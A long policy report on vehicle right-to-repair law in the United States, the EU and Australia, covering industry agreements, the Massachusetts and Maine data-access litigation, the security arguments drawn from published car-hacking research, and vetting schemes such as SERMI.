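The other explanation is that complaining is not worth the effort. A shop that can't finish a repair can send the car to a dealer and lose one job, or write to the carmaker and wait. Hanvey, who heads the Auto Care Association, as AAIA is now called, cites a 2024 survey in which shops reported sending one to five cars a month to dealers because they lacked data. The association has an interest in a high figure, but even if only one shop in a hundred sent one car a month, the total would exceed 30,000 cars a year, hundreds of times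 the number of complaints. Hanvey also describes a repair that took over three months because the shop could not reprogram a new tailgate motor.

NASTF responds that the Auto Care Association was collecting technicians' complaints itself and declined an offer to help resolve them. If so, some of the missing complaints were made but never submitted through the procedure. The association may have doubted that NASTF could resolve them, or may have found them more useful as evidence for a new law.

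The low number is weak evidence for either side. It would be stronger evidence if someone had counted the repairs that independent repairers had to give up and recorded the reasons, but GAO searched the published research and did not find enough to draw broad conclusions about limits on repair.

### The narrower agreement of 2023

In July 2023 the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, formed when the two carmakers' associations merged, signed a new agreement with two repair groups, the Automotive Service Association and the Society of Collision Repair Specialists. The agreement, reproduced in the Maryland Senate Finance Committee papers, reaffirms the 2014 promises and applies them to electric and hybrid cars. Carmakers also promised not to use telematics to evade their commitments, but they would share wireless repair data only under the same three conditions as before.

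The agreement left the 2014 dispute procedure in place and added a Vehicle Data Access Panel made up of only the three signatories. The panel must meet at least twice a year to discuss problems and work on solutions "where feasible". It has no independent chair and no deadline for dealing with a complaint. The signatories also agreed to support a federal law based on their commitments and to oppose any legislation that conflicted with them.

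Neither AAIA nor CARE, the two repair groups behind the 2014 memorandum, signed the new agreement. According to *M.O.Used*, an article in the pro-repair newsletter Fight to Repair, the Auto Care Association objected that the agreement was unenforceable and kept carmakers in control of repair data. MEMA, the parts makers' trade group, also rejected it. Scherer reports that the critics particularly wanted direct access to telematics data, which the agreement did not require.

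Tucker described the signatories as "a small group of repairers aligned with the automakers". That is a little unfair to the collision repairers' society, which says it represents over 6,000 businesses. But eight of the 14 independent repairers and associations that GAO interviewed worried that nobody could enforce either agreement. All eight carmakers in the study had joined the 2023 agreement or said they supported it.

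### How Congress cut down the REPAIR Act

The groups that had stayed out backed a federal bill, the Right to Equitable and Professional Auto Industry Repair (REPAIR) Act. According to Hanvey, it would have required carmakers to give repair data to anyone the owner chose, in the same way, at the same speed and for the same cost as they gave it to their dealers or themselves. Including the carmakers themselves would have extended the requirement to wireless data that they keep from their dealers. To meet objections about hacking, the sponsors had agreed that independents would receive the data under the same security protections as dealers.

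A House subcommittee approved the REPAIR Act by voice vote on 10 February 2026 (CollisionWeek, *REPAIR Act Advances Out of House Subcommittee for Second Consecutive Congress*, 2026). In May, the full Energy and Commerce Committee replaced most of it with a shorter set of provisions in the Motor Vehicle Modernization Act, a broader bill on vehicle safety (CollisionWeek, *U.S. House Energy and Commerce Codifies Industry MOUs*, 2026). The committee approved that broader bill 48 to 1 on 21 May (House Energy and Commerce Committee, *E&C Advances 16 Bills to Full House*, 2026).

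The new provisions appear in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7389* (2026), dated two days before the vote. They would turn the main promises of the 2014 memorandum and the 2015 agreement on heavy vehicles into legal duties. The duties would bind every carmaker, including any that had never endorsed the agreements or that withdrew from them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would treat a breach as an unfair or deceptive practice and could seek civil penalties.

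The bill would also benefit carmakers. It would limit their duties to those the industry had written in 2014 and 2015, and the FTC could not enforce later updates. It would also keep the old exception for telematics. Instead of granting access to wireless data, it would have the FTC study how carmakers restrict that access and report to Congress within four years. Representative Neal Dunn, the REPAIR Act's main sponsor, told SEMA News, in *U.S. House Committee Advances Legislation to Enact Right-to-Repair Provisions*, that the new version was "some progress" but failed to protect consumers and independent shops.

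The bill also makes the FTC the only enforcer but does not let it enforce the industry's dispute procedure. FTC officials had told GAO that complaints help them decide when to act, but that they had received few about access to repair data and that such complaints were hard to identify. If shops seldom complain because it is not worth the effort, a regulator that relies on complaints will miss many of the same problems.

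The committee argued most about preemption, the rule that a federal statute overrides a conflicting state one. The substitute lists kinds of state law that it would not preempt, such as those on dealer franchises, fraud and privacy. Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts pointed out that the list omits laws on what carmakers owe consumers, and warned that courts might strike down her state's repair law because of the omission. The committee's chairman, Brett Guthrie, replied that the bill preempts nothing. Legis1, a congressional news service, reports that Guthrie promised to work with the Massachusetts attorney general before the full House voted, but that the committee did not change the text. Jake Auchincloss, also of Massachusetts, cast the only vote against the bill.

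President Trump's "freedom to fix" memorandum did not create a federal right to get repair information for the whole car. Creating that right still required an act of Congress.

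## Massachusetts 2020 and Maine: wireless data and the security objection

Under the Massachusetts Act of 2013, a carmaker could withhold wireless repair data from independent shops as long as it also withheld it from its dealers. In November 2020, the state's voters approved a ballot law to close that gap, by about 75% to 25% according to CollisionWeek's *Federal Judge Dismisses Vehicle Manufacturer Lawsuit* (2025). Carmakers sued within the month, arguing that the law, usually called the Data Access Law, would force them to sell cars that hackers could control. Maine voters passed a similar law in 2023, which carmakers are also fighting.

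### What the 2020 law requires

The law changed the rules for the diagnostic port as well as for the wireless link. The law's text appears in *Automotive Right to Repair in Maine*, a collection of documents by two Maine legislators, Collamore and Roberts.

At the port, owners and independent repairers must be able to reach the car's diagnostic systems without the carmaker's authorisation, "directly or indirectly". The law allows an authorisation system only if it is the same for every make and model sold in the state and a body with no ties to a carmaker runs it. Carmakers say no such system exists, and the law did not assign anyone to create one.

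From model year 2022, any car with telematics must have an "inter-operable, standardized and open access platform" that is the same across all the carmaker's models. The platform must securely transmit all mechanical data that come directly from the car. Owners can read the data in a mobile app and give a repair shop access for as long as the repair takes, or for another period they agree on. Shops can also send commands to the car's parts through the platform if a repair requires it.

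The law goes further than parity with dealers, because it gives the car's owner a right to wireless data even if the carmaker's dealers never see that data. It kept the older exception for immobiliser codes, which repairers still get through NASTF's vetted system.

The timetable was short. The first 2022 models reached showrooms within months of the vote. According to a complaint carmakers later filed in Maine, they generally fix a design three to five years before releasing it.

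### A trial without a ruling

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' trade association, filed its suit on 20 November 2020. It argued that federal law preempted the state law because carmakers could not obey both and because the state law obstructed Congress's aims. It relied mainly on the federal Vehicle Safety Act, which forbids carmakers to sell cars they know have a safety defect. A judge refused to dismiss the case early (Seyfarth, *Federal Court Denies Early Bid By Massachusetts Attorney General To Dismiss Challenge*, 2021) and held a trial later in 2021. The state agreed not to enforce the law in the meantime.

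After the trial, the state asked the judge to reopen the evidence because Kia and Subaru had begun selling 2022 models in Massachusetts with telematics switched off. A car without telematics needs no telematics platform, so the state argued that carmakers could obey both laws after all. The carmakers replied in the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Plaintiff's Supplemental Brief Regarding Issues Raised in the Attorney General's Motion* (2022) that the two companies' choice changed nothing about the issues before the court. Whatever its legal merit, the state's argument was awkward, because the law was meant to open up wireless data and these cars no longer sent any.

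Judge Douglas Woodlock had still not ruled in March 2023, when a new attorney general, Andrea Campbell, announced that the state would start enforcing the law on 1 June. The Alliance asked for an emergency order to stop Campbell. Woodlock refused on 30 May and signalled that carmakers faced what the law firm Duane Morris (2023) called "an uphill battle".

### Two letters from the safety agency

Two weeks later, on 13 June 2023, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency that orders recalls of unsafe cars, sent a letter to lawyers at 22 carmakers. The agency had told the court in 2021 that the law raised safety concerns but, as Seyfarth (2023) points out, had taken no position on preemption until this letter.

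NHTSA read the law as requiring open remote access, including the ability to send commands. It warned that someone "here or abroad" could use this access to interfere with the steering, acceleration or brakes of many cars at once. In its view, a carmaker that provided this access would be selling cars with a known defect, so federal law overrode the state law. NHTSA also criticised carmakers that planned to switch telematics off, because emergency services use the data to find crashed cars and some carmakers use the link to fix safety faults.

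The letter also claimed that the 2014 memorandum already gave independent shops secure access to telematics. This was misleading because the memorandum largely excluded telematics.

On 22 August NHTSA wrote again, this time to the state's lawyers. The state had told the agency that carmakers could comply through a short-range link such as Bluetooth, which would work only for someone close to the car. NHTSA replied that federal law would not preempt this approach if carmakers implemented it carefully. Both sides accepted that the technology was not ready and that carmakers might need a reasonable time to develop it.

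The August letter was only partly a retraction, though some people call it one. NHTSA still thought it dangerous to let anyone send remote commands to many cars, but it changed its understanding of what the law required after the state offered a narrower reading. NHTSA added that it did not regard independent shops or owners as necessarily a greater risk than carmakers or dealers, and that anyone's ability to send remote commands called for vigilance. When the Alliance sued Maine in 2025, its complaint quoted the June letter and left out the August one.

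The short-range solution would still leave repairers at a disadvantage. The carmaker would learn of a fault first, because a repair shop could read it only once the car was nearby.

### The dismissal and the appeal

Judge Denise Casper took over the case in January 2025 and dismissed it on 11 February, more than three years after the trial. According to MLex's *US automakers fail to get Massachusetts right-to-repair law blocked* (2025), she found that the Alliance lacked standing, the legal right to bring the case, and had not proved that the law obstructed the purposes of Congress. Law360's summary, *Alliance for Automotive Innovation v. Andrea Joy Campbell*, adds that the decision rested on a limited reading of the law's scope. These grounds did not require the court to find that open remote access would be safe. The Alliance told WBUR (2025) that the decision would bring "potential security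 risks to our customers and their vehicles", and it appealed in March.

The US Court of Appeals for the First Circuit heard the case on 3 February 2026. The Alliance argued that the law lets carmakers control access only through a standardised system and, because none exists, in effect bars them from controlling access at all. According to *First Circuit Appears Skeptical About Aspects of Mass. Data Law* (Bigelow, 2026), one judge called this "a very good point" and was "troubled" by the result. Other judges pressed both sides on switching telematics off. Carmakers could then still sell cars in Massachusetts, but the cars would lack a feature that NHTSA considers important for safety.

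The judges urged the two sides to try mediation, with individual carmakers and repairers taking part, and to look for a technical solution. The attorney general's office refused in a letter of 25 February, saying that it had no power to amend the statute and that mediation would be "unproductive and dilatory". Its impatience is understandable after more than five years of delay, but the refusal meant the judges had to rule on a problem they had hoped engineers might solve.

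The First Circuit had not ruled by 24 August 2026 (Bigelow and Wilson, 2026, *Automotive Right to Repair Proceeds Cautiously While Awaiting First Circuit Decision*), and no decision has been reported since. Its rulings also bind the federal court in Maine.

### Maine's law and the missing independent body

About 84% of Maine's voters approved their own law in November 2023. It copies most of the Massachusetts text but calls for an "owner-authorized" platform instead of an open one. Unlike the Massachusetts law, it also requires the state's attorney general to designate an independent body to manage access to the data and keep it secure. The body's members come from the trade groups of carmakers, parts makers, parts sellers, repairers and dealers. If a carmaker refuses access, the owner or repair shop can sue for three times the loss or $10,000, whichever is greater.

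Carmakers had until 5 January 2025 to provide the platform, but the independent body still did not exist by that date. The legislature had asked the attorney general, Aaron Frey, to convene a working group on how to set it up, and he decided to wait for the group's report before designating anyone. Three days before the deadline, he nevertheless notified dealers that the platform requirement was about to take effect.

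The Alliance sued on 31 January. It argued that carmakers could not use the platform because the body meant to administer it did not exist, and that punishing them for this would violate their right to due process. This was a better argument than the one it had made in Massachusetts, because Maine had failed to do its own part under the law. Repairers in the working group replied that carmakers already had the necessary technology and plenty of time to ask about anything unclear. The Alliance also claimed in its lawsuit that in ten years under the 2014 memorandum nobody had taken a dispute through the full procedure, which is as ambiguous as the small number of complaints.

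The working group reported in February 2025, after ten meetings. Its members included the Alliance, Tesla, repairers, a dealer and privacy advocates, and they agreed unanimously on a much weaker body than the one voters had approved. The body would monitor carmakers, try to settle complaints informally and refer those it couldn't settle to the attorney general. It would not hold data or decide who could see it, and at first it could not make rules. Carmakers would remain responsible for security and would choose how to provide access.

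The legislature then passed a bill that dropped the platform. *2026 Shaping Up to Be Big Year* (Bigelow, 2025) describes the bill as a return to parity, under which a carmaker that let its dealers diagnose or repair cars over the wireless link had to offer owners and independents the same on fair terms. Governor Janet Mills vetoed that bill in January 2026. In April she signed another, which keeps most of the voters' requirements, creates a Motor Vehicle Right to Repair Commission to oversee compliance and gives carmakers until 1 September 2027 to provide the platform. The lawsuit had meanwhile been on hold. On 14 August 2026 the Alliance told the court that it would continue the case and file an amended complaint by 2 October.

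### Reading data and sending commands

"Access" covers activities with very different risks. Reading a fault code changes nothing in the car, but a command can move a part or replace the software that controls it. Mechanics need to send commands too, for instance to release an electronic parking brake before they change the pads. The risk also depends on how far from the car access is possible, because that determines how many cars one attacker can reach.

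| | Beside the car | From a distance |
|---|---|---|
| Reading data | Fault codes and sensor values from one car, with little danger | Fault codes and sometimes location from many cars, with a danger mainly to privacy |
| Sending commands | Tests and software changes on one car, where a malicious change could cause a crash | The same changes on many cars, possibly while they are moving |

Maine's working group agreed that some commands are safe when a technician is standing next to the car but could be dangerous when sent remotely. Carmakers have already decided that technicians should not send certain commands to a moving car. Some members also worried that an abusive partner could use the data to track a driver, although the repairers' representatives denied that the law added to this risk.

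Both ballot laws grant every kind of access in the table. NHTSA's August letter would keep only the column for access beside the car. A lawmaker could also allow remote reading but require a technician to be at the car to send commands, which would let a shop see a fault early without giving anyone remote control of the brakes. Neither ballot law makes this distinction. A similar distinction matters in AI, where an evaluator may need to read a model's activations but not to copy its weights.

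### What the known attacks exploited

Researchers at the University of Washington and the University of California, San Diego, carried out the best-known early experiments. In 2010 they plugged a laptop into a car's diagnostic port and found that they could stop the engine, apply the brakes or prevent the driver from braking. The legally required port gave them access, but the car's design made the attacks possible, because its computers carried out commands without checking who had sent them. Critics pointed out that anyone who can get inside a car to plug in a laptop can sabotage it by simpler means.

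In 2011 the same researchers showed that an attacker could take control of a car without entering it, through Bluetooth, a doctored music disc or a phone call to the car's telematics unit. These attacks exploited mistakes in the car's own software and had nothing to do with sharing data with repairers. The team also broke into a repair technician's J2534 adapter over the workshop's wireless network. An infected adapter could then attack every car it was plugged into. Dealers use these adapters too, so excluding independent repairers would not have removed the danger.

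The most famous demonstration came in July 2015, when two security researchers, Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek, took control of a Jeep Cherokee from about ten miles away and disabled its accelerator while a journalist drove it on a motorway. They got in over the mobile phone network, through a connection to the entertainment system that required no password, and then replaced the software on a chip that linked that system to the rest of the car. Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles, and NHTSA cites the recall in its June 2023 letter to support its warning. However, Fiat Chrysler had built this wireless link for its own services and had not opened it to independent repairers.

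A less famous case from the same year supports the carmakers better. Some insurers gave drivers a small wireless device that plugged into the diagnostic port and reported their mileage. A San Diego team controlled a Corvette's brakes at low speed by sending text messages to one of these devices. An outside company's product had allowed remote access to a port meant to be used by someone at the car.

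From 2022, the security researcher Sam Curry and several colleagues found flaws in the online systems of more than a dozen car brands. In 2024 they managed to register as a dealer on Kia's website, which let them locate, unlock and start a car if they knew its number plate. A flaw in a website for Subaru's employees let them do much the same and see a year of a car's movements. Neither flaw gave them control of the steering or brakes. The carmakers had built both systems for insiders, and the researchers got in by posing as them.

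In most of these cases, the weakness came from the carmaker's own design. This undermines the claim that cars are safe as long as carmakers alone control access. Wider access could still be harmful, because a platform that accepts commands from thousands of independent shops would need the same kind of login system that failed at Kia, with more accounts to protect.

### What a security gateway does

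After the Jeep demonstration, Fiat Chrysler began to put a security gateway into new models, from about model year 2018, and other carmakers introduced similar controls. The gateway is a component between the car's outward-facing connections, such as the port and the telematics unit, and the computers that run the engine, steering and brakes. A mechanic's tool can usually still read fault codes through it. To clear a code, test a part or load new software, the tool needs permission. The Alliance's complaint against Maine describes a common method:

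1. The tool asks for a protected function.
2. The car sends back a challenge, which works like a security question.
3. The tool either already holds the right answer, because the carmaker has supplied it, or passes the challenge to the carmaker's server.
4. If the answer is correct, the car unlocks the function.

A gateway therefore does two jobs. It separates wireless systems from the brakes and steering, which is the protection the Jeep lacked and requires no check on mechanics. It also checks who is using the port, which lets the carmaker block many repairs. The Data Access Law forbids carmakers to run that check themselves, but the experiments with the laptop, the adapter and the insurers' device show that the check serves a security purpose.

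Repair advocates want lawmakers to end the veto. In *Closing Shop*, Wiens, Proctor and O'Reilly (2026) call for a stop to "requiring secure gateways for regular repairs". But regular repairs often need dangerous commands. Releasing a parking brake, for example, is routine in a workshop but could cause a crash on a hill. A gateway could partly address this risk by accepting such a command only when the car is standing still with a technician beside it, whoever the technician works for. The EU's highest court has already ruled on what carmakers may demand before they give a repairer access.

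### The carmakers' best case and the reply

Carmakers can argue that some check on users is essential, that the law forbids carmakers from running their own and that nobody has built another. They do not have to show that independent mechanics are less honest than dealers' mechanics. If they are right, a carmaker that obeyed the law today would have to leave the port open to anyone with a cable. The complaint against Maine describes how an attacker could install software that disables the brakes a month after a repair, when it would be almost impossible to find out who did it. The carmaker would then have to recall the cars, even though the law had barred it from controlling who had access.

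They also object to the uniformity that both laws require. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2022) told the Massachusetts court that standardising authorisation was dangerous. A single system for all makes would indeed be a more valuable target than many separate ones, and one flaw could expose every make. But separate systems have their own flaws, as Curry's team found at several carmakers, and more people can test a shared design.

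The attacks on real cars show that the security objection has some merit, but repair advocates tend to dismiss all of it. The campaign group Secure Repairs, in *Statement on Ruling Upholding Massachusetts Auto Right to Repair Law*, praised Judge Casper for seeing through the industry's "empty arguments" about cyber risks. A better reply is that access needs a check, but carmakers don't have to run it. NASTF's system for immobiliser codes already shows that one organisation can vet outsiders for many makes, although carmakers take part in NASTF, so it might not meet the Massachusetts test of independence.

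Security is therefore a good reason to refuse remote commands to anyone who has not proved their identity, but a weak one for withholding fault codes from an owner's chosen mechanic. For commands sent from beside the car, security justifies a check on the user but doesn't settle who should run that check. Maine's working group discussed requiring carmakers to use third-party authenticators, outside bodies that would manage access to the data. The group decided against requiring them for now and suggested that the commission reconsider if repairers run into obstacles.

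## The European Union and Australia: vetted access and legal penalties

The European Union makes repair access a condition of selling a car. Before a new model goes on sale, a national authority must certify that it meets the Union's technical rules, a step called type approval. Regulation 715/2007 added a requirement to those rules that carmakers provide access to repair information, and Regulation 2018/858 took over and extended that requirement from September 2020. Since July 2022, Australia has relied on a competition regulator that can take carmakers to court.

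### Repair information as part of type approval

*Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018) requires carmakers to give independent businesses "unrestricted, standardised and non-discriminatory" access to diagnostic data, tools, software and repair information. Repair shops have this right, as do toolmakers, parts dealers and publishers of technical manuals.

Carmakers must put the information on a website in a standard format, so that a mechanic can search every make's site in much the same way. Parts dealers and publishers need data that a computer can process in bulk. Technicians must be able to reprogram a car with a generic adapter, such as one that follows the SAE J2534 standard used in the United States. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/699* (2026) amended these rules to add information for repairing electric-car batteries and calibrating driver assistance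 systems. It also entitles toolmakers to diagnostic data as detailed as the data the carmaker's own tools use.

Fees must be "reasonable and proportionate" and must not discourage independents from using the information. Carmakers must sell access by the hour, day, month and year, which helps shops that only occasionally service a particular make. As in the United States, there is no formula for calculating a fee that meets the standard.

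An approval authority can fine a carmaker that withholds information, or suspend or withdraw the model's approval. But its routine check is largely paperwork. The carmaker files a certificate declaring that it gives access, and under *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* the authority may presume this is true as long as nobody has complained. Until 2026, carmakers could supply the information up to six months after type approval, by which time the car might already be on the road. They must now supply it by the day the car goes on the market.

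### What the Court of Justice decided

A national court can ask the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, how to interpret EU law, and the answer binds courts in every member state. Repair chains and trade groups have used this procedure to settle what obligations carmakers have to them.

A German association of parts wholesalers lost the first important case in 2019. Kia let independents look up parts on its website, but the association wanted the underlying data so that its members could build catalogues. The Court held that Regulation 715/2007 did not require Kia to supply data in a form computers could process. By then the Union had already adopted the 2018 regulation, which does require data in that form.

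The same association sued the truckmaker Scania under the new rules and largely won in November 2023. Scania had let users search its website only one vehicle at a time. The Court required Scania to provide files that computers could process directly, but not to build an automated connection to its database. Scania also had to include vehicle identification numbers, which parts dealers use to find the exact part that fits. These numbers can count as personal data if whoever holds them can link them to an owner. Even then, data protection law does not excuse a carmaker from sharing them, as CLEPA, the European association of parts suppliers, emphasised.

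The most important ruling concerned the security gateway that Fiat Chrysler had also fitted to European cars. Its Italian company, FCA Italy, required mechanics to register and log in to a server, according to Taylor Wessing (2023). The IAAF, a British trade body for independent parts and repair businesses, says the diagnostic tool also had to stay connected to FCA's server while the mechanic changed anything in the car. A.T.U., a German garage chain, and Carglass, which replaces windscreens, brought a test case in Cologne. Carglass has to get past the gateway because many cars have a camera behind the windscreen that it must recalibrate after replacing the glass.

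FCA argued that it had to protect its cars against hackers. On 5 October 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union (2023) ruled for the repairers. According to Loyens & Loeff's *European Court of Justice rules on access to vehicle data*, the court reasoned that the 2018 regulation sets the conditions for access, that these do not include registering with the carmaker or connecting to its server, and that extra conditions would hinder competition. FCA had also relied on UN Regulation 155, an international rule on vehicle cybersecurity, but that rule expressly does not affect regional and national laws on access.

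Morgan Lewis' *European Court of Justice facilitates access to vehicle data* (2023) notes that the judgment covered both reading data and sending commands. The judges decided only that carmakers could not add their own conditions for access. As in the American decision on the Massachusetts law, they did not have to find that open access was safe. Carmakers still had a legal duty to protect their cars from hackers, but they could no longer set their own conditions for access, which was one of the obvious ways to do so.

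### How the Commission let security checks back in

After the judgment, the European Commission dropped the separate law on vehicle data it had been preparing and decided to amend the 2018 regulation instead. In *Access to OBD, turnaround from the Commission*, Brunamonti called this change surprising and somewhat worrying. The Commission now accepts that the old access rules did not take enough account of cybersecurity. Its amendment, in force since 23 June 2026, limits carmakers to a closed list of checks, which become stricter as a technician does more to the car.

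| What the technician does | What the carmaker may require |
|---|---|
| Reads fault codes or the vehicle's identification number, or uses functions that emissions law keeps open | No authentication |
| Gets other data without changing the car | An authenticated tool, one online connection to obtain a digital pass, and a record of the car and tool |
| Tests a part, resets a service light or calibrates a sensor | The same, plus proof of who the repair business is and a record of every operation |
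| Makes a lasting change to the car's settings, such as configuring a new component | The same, plus a continuous online connection during the work |
| Reprograms a control unit or pairs a replacement part with the car | The same, plus the identity of the individual technician and a record of the car's condition before and after |

A repair business only has to show that it does genuine work in the motor trade and has liability insurance of at least €1 million for injuries and €500,000 for property damage. The carmaker may not add other criteria. Individual technicians don't have to be identified if a recent independent audit shows that the business can identify them itself.

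FCA's two conditions have therefore partly returned, since a mechanic who reprograms a car may again have to prove their identity and stay online. But the toolmaker, rather than the carmaker, now verifies the repairer or accepts a certificate from an independent body, and then vouches for the repairer to the carmaker under a pseudonym. Without the pseudonym, a carmaker could list the independent shops that repair its cars and track how much work each one does. The carmaker can learn a repairer's identity only for specific purposes, such as investigating a cyberattack, illegal tampering or a warranty claim, and the toolmaker must then tell the repairer.

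A carmaker that suspects serious misuse can immediately suspend access for a tool, a business or a technician. It must notify the approval authority at the same time and send its evidence. The authority has ten days to review the decision and can order the carmaker to restore access. A wrongly suspected shop could still lose ten days of work on that make, but it doesn't have to sue to get the decision reviewed.

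The amendment also has a stronger parity rule than the 2013 Massachusetts one. If a carmaker uses a remote connection for diagnosis or repair, it must offer independents access too, even if its dealers have none. Carmakers may limit independents to reading data while a car is moving, provided they limit their dealers too. However, the closed list of checks does not cover remote connections. For these, a carmaker may set any condition that is necessary and proportionate for security or to prevent tampering, and it may charge for the service. Disputes about access could easily move from the port to the remote connection.

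Toolmakers take on much of the cost. A carmaker may require them to meet a recognised information security standard, test their tools against its requirements and store records of repairs. It must not demand more of them than of its own tools and suppliers, but a small toolmaker may still find these demands expensive to meet. Several duties to supply toolmakers with software and technical information start only between late 2026 and June 2028, so it is too early to know whether tools that cover several makes will work as well as the carmakers' own.

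### How SERMI vets people who handle theft-related information

Key codes and immobiliser data go through a stricter system called SERMI, short for "security-related repair and maintenance information". ILAC's *SERMI scheme* traces it to an EU regulation of 2008, but most European countries were due to launch it only in April 2024, according to DEKRA's *Conformity Assessment Body (CAB) for safety-related vehicle data* (2024). Carmakers and independent businesses manage the scheme jointly. It divides the work of vetting among several organisations:

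1. A national accreditation body confirms that an inspection company, such as DEKRA, is competent to carry out the checks.
2. The inspection company approves the repair business and separately authorises each employee who will handle the information. It checks that the business is genuine and insured, that the employee works there, and that neither has a relevant criminal record.
3. A trust centre, the firm Digidentity, provides digital certificates and the tools for managing each person's authorisation.
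4. The technician uses the certificate to log in to a carmaker's website, and the carmaker checks that it is still valid.

An approval lasts up to five years. If a business or employee stops meeting the conditions, the inspection company can withdraw the authorisation, and the certificate then stops working with every carmaker. A carmaker that suspects someone of theft has to persuade the inspection company to withdraw the authorisation, rather than keep its own blacklist.

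A single organisation runs NASTF's American system, whereas SERMI relies more on outside inspectors and keeps carmakers further removed from decisions about access. SERMI also requires time and money from repairers, and how much they benefit depends on the work they do. In Britain, where the scheme is voluntary, Garage Talk's *Voluntary SERMI UK scheme offers minimal business case for garages* reports that the IAAF sees little reason for a garage to join unless it often codes keys or repairs door locks.

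### Australia's duty to offer information at fair market value

The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) concluded in 2017 that carmakers had an incentive to withhold repair information to send work to their dealers. Parliament responded with the Motor Vehicle Service and Repair Information Sharing Scheme, which took effect on 1 July 2022 and covers cars and light vans built since 2002. A carmaker that supplies information to any repairer in Australia, including a dealer, must publish an offer to supply it to all of them. It must usually deliver the information immediately after a repairer pays, and it cannot refuse because of copyright or confidentiality. The scheme excludes telematics and highly automated driving systems.

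The price may not exceed fair market value, which Australian courts define as what a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. The law lists factors to consider, including the carmaker's costs, expected demand and the prices charged to other repairers and overseas. The ACCC's *Motor Vehicle Service and Repair Information Sharing Scheme* (2025), a submission to a government review, explains why this test is hard to enforce. A carmaker can justify a high price by pointing to low demand, and the high price then keeps demand low. Prices for other makes are also a poor guide, because software for a Mazda is no use on a Ford.

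Overseas prices do not settle whether a price is excessive either, because the comparison can depend on the length of the subscription. According to the Australian Treasury's *Review of the Motor Vehicle Service and Repair Information Sharing Scheme* (2026), Toyota charged A$21 for a day's access in Australia in July 2025, when a day in the United States cost about A$38. But a year cost A$2,200 in Australia and about A$777 in the United States.

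The Treasury found that the price of the information was not a major complaint. Repairers objected more to the special hardware that some carmakers' software needs, which the price limit does not cover. Initial access for one of the ten most common makes could cost more than A$7,000, even without that hardware. Carmakers also complained about the cost of running the scheme, which their trade association put at an average of A$120,000 a year for each brand, against A$20,000 in revenue.

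### Two kinds of restricted information

The Australian scheme requires a police check, proof of the person's connection with the repair business and a declaration that the car's owner has authorised the work for access to security information such as key codes. Most respondents to the Treasury's review accepted these conditions. According to anecdotal reports, technicians share logins, which would defeat the purpose of individual checks. The scheme also has no penalty for a repairer who misuses the information.

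Among countries with such a scheme, only Australia also restricts safety information, to protect mechanics from electrocution and fire. This includes information about high-voltage, electric propulsion and hydrogen systems and anything connected to them, which in an electric car can mean almost everything. To get access, a technician must first complete suitable training, usually a course of about ten hours on shutting down and restarting a high-voltage battery.

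Carmakers were supposed to keep this information separate so that other repairers could still access the rest. Many found this impractical because they write their manuals for the world market and mix the two kinds of information. Some therefore require the training even for mechanics who only want to repair petrol cars. Some companies that compile data for several makes removed information from their products to avoid breaking the law. As a result, independents lost access to information they had been able to use before 2022.

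The ACCC wants to abolish the restriction. It argues that workplace safety law already requires training, and says it knows of no incidents from when the information was freely available. The Treasury preferred to drop the duty to separate the information but keep some assurance that only trained people use it. It suggested making proper use a condition of the sale, so that a shop would break its contract if it let an untrained mechanic use the information.

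Vetting does not seem to be the main obstacle for most shops. In the Treasury's survey of 308 repairers, 82% had recently had trouble getting information. Of those, 66% said the information was incomplete or unavailable, and only 27% had difficulty meeting the safety or security requirements. Respondents chose to take part, so the survey probably overstates how common problems are, but it still gives some idea of which matter most.

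### The scheme adviser and the regulator

The government appointed an industry body, the Australian Automotive Service and Repair Authority (AASRA), as scheme adviser. AASRA collects carmakers' offers, helps repairers, reports widespread problems to the ACCC and nominates mediators. It also sells a vetting service that about half of the listed brands use. Membership costs A$90 a year before tax, and clearance for security information adds A$210 for each person. The Australian Treasury found that this central service was probably cheaper than separate checks by each carmaker. But the Treasury noted that AASRA had little competition and suggested that AASRA publish its revenue from the scheme.

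A repairer with a complaint must first write to the carmaker and can ask for mediation if the two have not agreed after two days. By the time of the review, repairers and carmakers had used formal mediation only once. In 2023–24 alone, AASRA received 3,546 requests for help and 92 reports of missing information, about 90% of which it resolved. Repairers seem to find it easier to ask for help than to start a formal dispute.

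The ACCC can take a carmaker to court for failing to make a proper offer or for charging more than fair market value, with a maximum penalty of A$10 million for a company. For some lesser breaches, it can demand a fixed penalty without a trial by issuing an infringement notice. It cannot do this for the two most important duties, so unless a carmaker agrees to change its conduct, the ACCC must bring a full court case or do without a penalty. It has asked for the power to issue notices for those duties too, and the Treasury supported the idea.

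Repairers had seen little public enforcement by then. In the scheme's first three years, AASRA referred 17 matters to the ACCC, and only one led to a public outcome, a penalty of A$18,780 that Honda paid in September 2024. The ACCC's *Honda pays penalty for alleged breach* reports that for almost two years Honda allegedly sold its software only by annual subscription, although the scheme requires it to offer shorter ones.

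The ACCC brought its first court case under the scheme in August 2026, against Subaru's Australian company. According to the ACCC's *Concise Statement* (2026), Subaru gave its dealers laptops loaded with diagnostic and programming software. For the first few months it offered independent repairers only documents. From October 2022 it offered to have its own technician install software updates in a customer's car over the internet. The repairer had to buy a particular interface device and a yearly subscription, for A$2,607 in the first year, and could wait up to ten working days for the first update.

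Two repairers paid, including O'Brien Glass, which needed the software to recalibrate cameras on windscreens. Subaru allegedly told O'Brien that it did not supply "diagnostic tooling" and refunded its money, then later refunded the other repairer. The ACCC alleges that no independent repairer obtained the software from Subaru in more than two years. It is seeking court penalties, and no ruling has been reported.

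### Lawsuits, approval authorities and fines compared

Private lawsuits have produced the clearest results. The Carglass judgment came about 17 months after the Cologne court referred the case, and it applied to every carmaker in the Union. But the claimants were large companies. Carglass belongs to Belron, which also owns O'Brien in Australia and Safelite in the United States. A small garage could hardly have paid for such a case. The victory was also incomplete, because the Commission changed the rules less than three years later. The new rules again let carmakers check technicians, but not decide who gets access, and the judgment gave carmakers a reason to accept them.

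Approval authorities can impose the strongest sanction, which is to withdraw a model's approval, but there is no well-known case of one doing so over repair information. Withdrawal would stop sales of a popular car, and perhaps idle a factory, because repair information was missing. The authorities may have solved some problems privately, but repairers in the best-known disputes went to court. The power to review a suspension within ten days is more modest but may prove more useful.

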